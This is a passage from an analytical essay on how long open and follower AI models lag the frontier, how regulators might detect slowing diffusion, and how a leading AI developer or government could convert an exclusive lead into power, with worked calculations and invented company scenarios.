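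A simple test for a trend is to check the order of the lags. If there is no trend, every order is equally likely. Three lags can come in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so each will be longer than the last one time in six by chance. With four lags, this happens one time in 24. Four record-setting releases in a row, each further behind than the last, are therefore a reasonable minimum for treating a change as more than noise.

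This test is slow, because four releases span nine months if they are three months apart and 18 months if they are six months apart. The recent exclusive window was seven or eight months, so a regulator who waited for the test might not confirm the slowdown until the leader had had time to use its advantage.

Watching more signals helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If eight independent signals each had a one-in-24 chance of a false alarm, at least one would go off 29% of the time. Real signals also share causes. A chip shortage could widen the compute ratio, delay two releases and push up the running lag. An analyst should not count these effects as four separate pieces of evidence.

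### The zero gap forecast for 3 December

In June 2026 Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted how far open models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (*Prediction*, 2026). The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line of best fit, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin warned against believing this. The same analysis on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. On coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks they had fallen somewhat further behind. The Intelligence Index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so fast progress in coding could easily look like general progress.

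On the predicted day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. This isn't an exact test of the forecast, because Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which the firm's *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate of general capability. But Claude Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of the best open model on that index, which is far from parity.

The predicted date also depended heavily on the choice of models. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in mid-September 2026. If the second point is instead GLM-5.2, an ordinary release that was 3.4 months behind in June, the line reaches zero six months later, in late March 2027.

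A more basic reason to distrust the trend line is that followers catch up partly by distilling the leader's models and not repeating its failed experiments, and both advantages shrink as the gap narrows. Cutting the gap from one month to zero may therefore be much harder than cutting it from ten months to nine.

In *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, another analyst redrew the chart using Epoch AI's index and got a noticeably different result, without the sudden collapse at the end. The post suggests this is because the original lacked the logistic curve that item response theory uses. That can't be the whole explanation, because applying such a curve to a single test leaves the models in the same order and so doesn't change any lag. The curve matters only when an index combines several tests, where it changes how much each one counts.

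People have also been too quick to conclude that followers weren't catching up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open models had still not matched OpenAI's o1-preview on it eleven months after that model's release, and the author took this as a sign that the gap wasn't shrinking. But on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, an open model had caught up within eight and a half months.

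A single impressive release can mislead just as badly. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead". Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was well below the best American models at hacking.

### Why the published trends differ

| Source and subject | Earlier lag | Later lag | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open models in general | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
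| AISI, open models on cyber | 6–10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (models from April to June 2026) | Narrower |
| CAISI, Chinese models in general | 8 months (May 2026) | 6 months (July 2026) | Narrower |
| Cloutier and colleagues, first models of each era | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8–6 months (agents) | Narrower |
| Dborin, average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months | None |

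The increase Epoch AI reported is too small to count as evidence that diffusion is slowing, and the capability gap barely changed either. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about 7 points in October 2025 and at 8 points in May 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The narrowing in AISI's cyber tests is larger, but that comparison includes only closed models from before the leaders' April jump in hacking ability. Followers may have been copying old advances faster while the leaders made a new one.

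CAISI's chart from May looks gloomier, with the gap apparently widening, but timing accounts for some of this. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, one day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and the gap between them was 460 points on CAISI's scale. V4 Pro was only 199 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, from February. How far behind followers appear therefore depends partly on whether a leader or a follower has just released a model. In its next assessment, CAISI (2026) found a shorter lag, though on a revised set of tests.

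On balance, the lag in months was flat or falling through mid-2026, and the evidence for a slowdown is weak. But none of these series can show the effect of the November measures, because even K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before the export rule took effect. The figures are most useful as a baseline for 2027 models.

### Reading the earlier signals

The compute ratio should move first, because a developer needs chips months before it can release what it trained on them. In the simple model used earlier, where leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, each doubling of the ratio adds

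log 2 / log 10 = 0.30 years,

or about 3.6 months, to the lag. The trouble is that outsiders can hardly measure the ratio. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4 Pro. Its estimates for two leading models of 2025, both labelled speculative, are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. The ratio is therefore about 7 or about 52, depending on which one counts as the leader, and Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. Spending on chips and data centres is a cruder measure, but analysts can follow it from year to year.

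Missed release dates are easier to observe. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay and then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, so the delay was not the start of a retreat from open release.

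The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is more worrying because it could last several months and because harder distillation is one reported cause. On 20 November, OpenAI published test results suggesting that distillation will get even harder. According to Radar Digital, attempts to extract the models' protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, this is one delay at one company, and an ordinary engineering problem could also explain it. That explanation would be much less likely if Moonshot or DeepSeek had a similar delay.

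Epoch AI's scores give an idea of how much it can matter when one follower keeps its model closed. In April 2026, Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155, while Kimi K2.6, the best open model that month, scored 152. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so the gap is worth about three months. By keeping Muse Spark closed, Meta may therefore have left the open frontier about three months further back than if it had released the model openly, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

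TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a December policy with three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the best open model, but one that equals or beats it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. At the top tier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights.

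The policy gets stricter as DeepSeek catches up. The company could fairly easily release a model that trails Moonshot's, but a model that eliminated the lag in hacking would face the hardest test. If every open developer adopted the same rule, none could advance the open frontier in these areas without special approval. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, and adds that clearing a model for its website will not automatically clear the weights for download. The sign that diffusion is slowing would be a DeepSeek flagship that customers can use online but still can't download months later.

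In October China's government proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets this as Beijing showing that it can stop the outflow of models, not deciding to do so. Such a proposal is worth recording, but it becomes a signal that diffusion is slowing only when a developer withholds a model because of it.

Counting followers somewhat reduces the reliance on a single company. CAISI observed in late 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. By Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, Moonshot and Amazon both had open models less than six months behind, though Amazon's was within that limit by only a few days. Raschka gives the lag on that date only for the best Chinese and best American models, so other companies may also have been less than six months behind.

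Anyone counting followers should also consider whether the same event could set back several of them at once. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are under the same government, and all three have collected output from Claude. If Google and Meta also block other developers from training on their models' outputs, as OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to, several followers could slow down at the same time. Amazon has different regulators and can use its own data centres, so including it gives more protection against a joint slowdown than a fourth Chinese developer would.

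A useful measure from held-out tests is the leader's margin on a private test minus its margin on a similar public one. In CAISI's May results, Opus 4.6 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 16 points on the private PortBench and by five on the public SWE-Bench Verified, a difference of 11. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's two programming tests gives 33. This doesn't show that public scores now overstate followers' ability three times as much, because the two comparisons use different tests, leaders and followers. Showing a trend would require repeating the same pair of tests on the next Kimi or DeepSeek model.

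One long wait before a leader's release is also weak evidence that diffusion is slowing. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Someone who started keeping records in 2026 might take the 114 days as a sign of growing secrecy, even though OpenAI had waited almost twice as long three years earlier.

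Longer waits before release can hide a slowdown in diffusion. If leaders hold models for two months longer before releasing them, and followers that rely on their own research take two months longer to reach the same level, the release lag stays the same.

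## Weighing frontier share against diffusion

Slow diffusion is neither necessary nor sufficient for dangerous concentration, although slower copying does make some power grabs easier. If it were necessary, a high frontier share would be harmless while rivals copied quickly, and a regulator could safely wait until rivals began taking longer to copy. The argument from fast copying relies on this assumption. It also comes close to treating slow diffusion as sufficient, because it counts the same high share as strong evidence of danger once copying slows.

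### What a short lead leaves behind

A head of state who already commands obedient AI forces could seize power even if others had the same AI capabilities, so a sudden coup doesn't require slow diffusion. A company can also gain power gradually while rivals copy everything it makes, because it keeps whatever it bought each time it was ahead.

Suppose a company pulls ahead three times a year, and rivals catch up after four months each time. If each lead brings in an extra $4 billion and the company spends half of that on chips, it buys $6 billion worth of chips a year that it couldn't otherwise have afforded. If chips last five years, the extra stock of chips levels off at $30 billion, even though the lag stays at four months.

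Anthropic's accounts show how quickly revenue can turn into computing power. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. It spent $9.9 billion of its third-quarter revenue, or 58%, on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates lasted two years, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would grow by a factor of (4/3)² ≈ 1.8, even if each company could copy the other's models within weeks.

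Investors also provide funding. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads an earlier version of the filing as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If the plan works, the money Anthropic gets from one lead will help it build the next.

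Cheap open models could interrupt this process by reducing how much a developer earns from its lead. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models don't need a large market share to hold prices down, since closed developers have to compete with them on price anyway. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

That is only about 3% of what the company would otherwise have earned in the third quarter, and revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of open models from that of OpenAI's price cuts. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, but the company mainly blamed expensive short-term compute. By late 2026, then, price competition had slightly slowed Anthropic's revenue growth but had not stopped the company from buying more computing power.

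Competition could have a much larger effect later. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, with $70 billion due in the 12 months from 30 September, but its customers have contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's $965 billion valuation in May depended on annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030 and gross margins of 40% to 50%. Investors who paid that price were betting that copying would not eliminate the profit.

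If they were wrong, Anthropic would lose much of its power, but that power might not spread very widely. Google is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing capacity, under a commitment worth at least $121 billion. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google would still have the data centres and could use them for its own models or rent them to someone else.

### Running more copies of the same model

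If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that company is more powerful because it can run ten times as many copies. More efficient ways of running a model don't change that ratio, because both companies benefit from them.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 7 million workers. Dividing the company's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000, so the figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI stresses that its estimate doesn't mean 7 million people could lose their jobs, because AI still can't do many of the tasks that people do.

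Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after launching Kimi K3, which shows the difference between having a model and being able to serve it. Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners* reports that Z.ai is building a one-gigawatt data centre to serve its own models. Shortages like Moonshot's may get worse, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

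Open weights may even increase the income of whoever owns the chips. Lin Qiao, who runs the hosting company Fireworks, says that a tenfold fall in cost leads to a hundredfold rise in use. Total spending would grow tenfold, since customers would buy 100 times as many tokens at a tenth of the price. Qiao's company profits from heavy use of open models, so the forecast is hardly neutral. But if it is even roughly right, cheap models shift revenue from closed developers to data-centre owners, and five companies already own 71% of the world's AI computing power.

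A public body could buy its own chips. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) warns that open weights without public computing leave the ability to audit AI with whoever owns the processors. If public computing offers only closed models, whoever runs the scheme decides who may use them. The paper suggests combining public computing with open weights, for instance through a cooperative whose rules guarantee access to open-weight models.

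The number of copies of a model that someone can run matters less for some defensive work. A court could examine one disputed system with a few copies of a good model, and thousands more would add little. The number matters much more when attackers and defenders must search the same huge network, or when AI systems replace the staff of a ministry.

### Customers who could leave

A leader might also keep its customers after rivals catch up. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means customers who were already paying a year ago now spend about nine times as much. This shows that they use Claude far more than before, but they may still be able to replace it.

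Other evidence suggests that many customers could switch providers. Anthropic's customers have contracted to spend $13.8 billion, which is less than the company earned in the third quarter alone, and 79% of its revenue comes from usage charges rather than subscriptions. The legal software company Spellbook reportedly moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In Mozilla's survey, half of developers used both open and closed models, and only 21% used closed models alone.

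High costs give customers a strong motive to consider other models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's claim that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. An investor quoted in a later Axios article expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

Open models can also make it easier to switch models later. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and that publicly reusable resources can reduce the work of adopting a competing model. A company that has built its own tests and connections around one open model can often reuse them with another.

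Switching still costs money. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model costs about 60% as much as the leading closed one, so a firm that pays $1 million a month would save $400,000 a month by moving. If testing the new model, checking its security and retraining staff cost $3 million, the firm would need seven and a half months to recover that money. OpenAI and Anthropic together have been releasing a new model about every 51 days, so the firm might want to switch back before then.

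Software can make this choice automatically. In October, Google launched an agent that chooses between its own Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model for a customer owns the relationship with that customer. If so, easy switching between models weakens the model developers but could strengthen a company that controls the service choosing between them.

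Countries have more trouble leaving the leading American models. Kahn summarises a Financial Times report that the British government was studying what would happen if it lost access to them, partly because the United States had restricted Fable 5 in June. Britain's £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and £500 million fund for domestic AI together amount to much less than Anthropic spends on computing power in one quarter. Britain could run an open model instead, but it would still need hardware to run it on and might be months behind an attacker with a better model.

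So dependence gives little lasting power over ordinary firms, at least in 2026. It more plausibly gives lasting power over governments, and over organisations that have handed over an entire process and no longer employ people who could do it.

### Contracts and influence over the law

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even at full value, the four contracts together would equal less than 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, so the money gives a company little power. The more important advantages are access to classified networks, staff with security clearances and officers who learn to plan around one supplier's product, none of which a competitor gains by matching the supplier's benchmark scores.

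An army that hires four suppliers depends less on any one of them. Open weights reduce that dependence further, because the army can run a downloaded model on its own machines without asking the developer. This protects the army from its suppliers, but it doesn't protect citizens if the army is the threat. It could even make a coup easier, because the army would no longer need help from a company that might refuse.

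A model made only for a government may also be missing from every measurement of the lag, because outsiders can't compare a follower with a model they don't know exists. In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei warned that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security service. His example concerns China, but the measurement problem applies to any state.

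Leading companies can also influence the rules their competitors must follow. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. This is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 10% for one that earns $100 million. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to promote expensive rules that only it could easily meet. Amodei replies that many of the regulations Anthropic has favoured apply only to the most advanced models or exempt companies that earn or spend less than a certain amount. An exemption would spare the smaller company this cost, though a firm just above the limit would still pay a larger share of its revenue than the leader.

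Kahn points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation inevitably creates monopolies. But developing frontier AI, unlike opening a restaurant, requires billions of dollars' worth of computer chips, so even a modest rule adds to barriers that are already high.

Companies that favour open models have political influence too. In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others publicly defended open weights in the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban and decided against it. We can't tell how much the letter contributed, but it shows that a leading developer faces opposition when it lobbies. Some of that opposition came from other very large companies,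 though, which might not object to a law that favoured all of them.

Of these routes, turning revenue into chips has the strongest evidence, while the evidence for political influence is weaker. None has yet given a company control over a country. But all of them can operate while the lag stays short, so a regulator can't dismiss a high share just because rivals copy quickly.

### When slow diffusion isn't enough

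If followers fall from six months behind the frontier to 18, a company alone at the frontier gains an extra year to use its advantage, but where four independent companies are level, each still faces three rivals with equally good models.

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. The inverse of this sum gives the effective number of competitors:

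*N* = 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ²,

where *s*ᵢ is each company's share. Four companies with 25% each give *N* = 4. If two of them act as one, the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and *N* falls to 2.7. If one government can direct all four, *N* is effectively 1 for any decision that government controls.

Patience says Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier in October, when it released Muse Wonder. By that count there are four leaders, but they aren't fully independent, because Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it, and all four companies are American. Even if they are level on general tests, they may differ in hacking ability or in the models they haven't released. Having four leaders is therefore a good reason to worry less about any one of them, but a much weaker reason to worry less about the American government or an agreement among the companies.

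Law can also reduce the danger from a technology that rivals are slow to copy. The Dutch company ASML has for years been the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, yet it has not become a danger to Dutch democracy. The government decides which countries may buy the machines, ASML depends on specialist suppliers for key parts, and the machines are useless outside a customer's factory. An AI company is harder to restrain in this way because it can use its own product, and can do so in private.

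An effective limit on a leading AI developer would therefore have to cover the models it keeps to itself. An inspector would need access to those models that did not depend on the company, and the power to stop their use. Amodei says that institutions such as courts can decentralise power, and Ma reports that Amodei supports a body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its member firms, although a government agency oversees it. A similar body for AI would know the industry well but might be too close to the few companies it supervised.

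Anthropic is also limited internally by a trust, which generally elects a majority of the board and whose members have no financial interest in the company. On most other matters, a company organised by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes after the listing. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That makes the trust a weaker safeguard than a law, because the people most likely to need restraining have a large say in whether it continues. These internal limits also don't restrain a government that takes control of the model.

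Diffusion can slow down while the capability gap shrinks. If followers take 12 months instead of six to match each level the leader reaches, but the leader's progress falls to a third of its former rate, the gap shrinks from six months of progress at the old rate to four.

### Waiting for proof of a slowdown

Slower copying still increases the danger from plans that need an exclusive ability, so regulators have good reason to watch for it. The difficulty is that they may confirm it too late. The total delay is

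time to detect the slowdown + time to agree on a response + time for the response to work.

The four record-setting releases needed to confirm a trend take at least nine months at recent rates, and legislation can easily take another year. The distillation bill, for example, still hadn't passed seven months after its introduction. Together, measurement and legislation could take 21 months, much longer than the seven or eight months for which Anthropic was recently the only developer with some abilities.

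Governments can act much faster by executive order, as the United States did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release. Detection is then the main source of delay, and a regulator might reasonably act on fewer releases.

Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% estimate that diffusion has slowed. If nothing has changed, three releases in a row will each have a longer lag than the last one time in six, and four will do so one time in 24. Suppose a real slowdown would produce the same patterns 60% and 50% of the time. After three lengthening lags, the probability of a slowdown is

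(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1/6) = 29%.

After four releases, the same calculation gives 57%. Waiting for the fourth release makes the regulator considerably more confident, but it also gives a leader three to six more months to act.

False alarms also do harm. Customers went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The British review addresses the fear that even brief delays in getting the best models could reduce productivity and leave companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Sacks warns that requiring approval for new models would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Some mistakes would also be permanent, because a government that forced a leading developer to publish its weights could not take them back after discovering that diffusion had never slowed.

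The right amount of evidence therefore depends on what the regulator proposes to do. Let *p* be the probability that diffusion has slowed, *H* the expected harm if it has, *e* the fraction of that harm a measure would prevent, and *C* the measure's cost. The measure is worth taking if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a real slowdown would cause an expected harm of $1 trillion, and two measures could each prevent a tenth of it. An inspection scheme costing $100 million would be worthwhile if *p* were above 0.1%. Halting leading developers' training, at a cost of $50 billion, would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 50%. In this example, the regulator should begin inspections before any lag has lengthened but shouldn't order a halt until the fourth release.

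Nobody can reliably quantify the harm of losing a democracy, and the result depends heavily on *H* and *e*. But the calculation shows why it is a mistake to demand the same proof for every measure. Keeping dated records of internal use, guaranteeing inspectors access and paying a second supplier are easy to reverse. They would also help against power that builds up while diffusion is fast, so they would still have some value after a false alarm.

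A government could agree in advance on stronger measures tied to particular signals. For example, it might decide now that a running lag of more than 200 days will trigger an urgent inspection of the leader's unreleased models. This removes most of the time needed to agree on a response. But it also gives companies a reason to influence the measurement, so the regulator should use held-out tests and more than one index.

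### A procedure for judging a high share

A reader faced with a high frontier share can work through the evidence in this order.

1. Identify who holds the share. Count models, chips and users separately, then find out who controls each leading company and which government has authority over it.
2. Correct the lag. Measure it on held-out tests of abilities that could confer power, add the time the leader's models spend unreleased, and estimate how much longer followers would need without distillation.
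3. Ask who receives the capability. A rival that serves the same government is a weaker check than an independent court, a foreign company or a model that anyone can download and afford to run.
4. Compare the exclusive window with the conversion time, counting only the steps that need an exclusive ability. Repeat the comparison for the next few years, because new chips, contracts and installed systems can shorten the conversion time while the lag stays the same.
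5. Check the signals of a slowdown, then choose measures whose cost fits the strength of the evidence.

We have to make the corrections before the comparison because a few months can change the result. We check the signals last because they show whether the window is likely to grow, which is useful only once we know how much room there is.

### Three invented situations

Ash, Birch and Cedar are imaginary AI companies, each leading in a separate situation. In each situation, analysts list a different set of 100 demanding tasks that at least one model can do, and the leader's share is the number of those tasks that only its model can do.

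| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier share | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| Published lag on a general index | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Lag on held-out hacking tests | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |
| Time unreleased | 1 month | 3 months | 2 months |
| Exclusive window | 5 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Who catches up | Three companies in three countries, one with open weights | One company that serves the same government | Several companies, one with open weights |
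| Conversion time | 12 months | 4 months | 20 months now, 7 months in two years |
| Signals of a slowdown | None | None | None |

Ash has a 70% share, but rivals in other countries match its systems within five months, and hosts offer an equally good open model soon afterwards. Its home country's government and army don't use its systems. A seizure of power would take 12 months of work that AI can speed up threefold and eight months of work that it can't, for a total of 12/3 + 8 = 12 months. That is more than twice the five months rivals need to catch up, so fast diffusion is a good reason not to give Ash's share much weight. This would hold even if analysts had missed several months of private use. A regulator should keep records of Ash's releases and repeat the comparison if the army starts buying from it.

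Birch looks safest at first because it has the lowest share and the shortest published lag. Its army already uses its systems, so a seizure would require only twelve months of work at normal speed. AI can speed up ten of those months fivefold but not the other two, which reduces the total to 10/5 + 2 = 4 months. Rivals seem to catch up in two months, which suggests that Birch wouldn't have enough time to finish a seizure.

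The corrected figures reverse this. Birch's staff have the model three months before the public does, and followers take another five months to match it on hacking, so the window is eight months. Either correction alone would make the window five months, which is still longer than the conversion time. If Birch also stopped selling its best model, and followers needed two more months without the model's outputs, the window would grow to ten months.

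The only company that catches up with Birch sells to the same government and publishes no weights, so even its success would give courts and opposition parties little protection. The regulator should give independent inspectors access to the army's systems and Birch's unreleased models now, without waiting for diffusion to slow, and make sure that people outside the government can use a comparable model.

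Despite its 80% share, Cedar poses little danger of a sudden seizure this year. Its government would first have to install its systems, and installation accounts for most of the 18 months that AI can't shorten. Another two months of digital work brings the conversion time to 20 months, compared with a window of eight months.

The government has already ordered the systems, though, and expects to finish installing them in two years. The part that AI can't speed up will then fall from 18 months to five, and the conversion time will fall to seven months. The danger will have arrived while the diffusion lag stayed at six months, so a regulator who watched only the lag would miss it. The time to add a second supplier, outside inspection and staff who can run the ministries without Cedar is while the installation is still under way.
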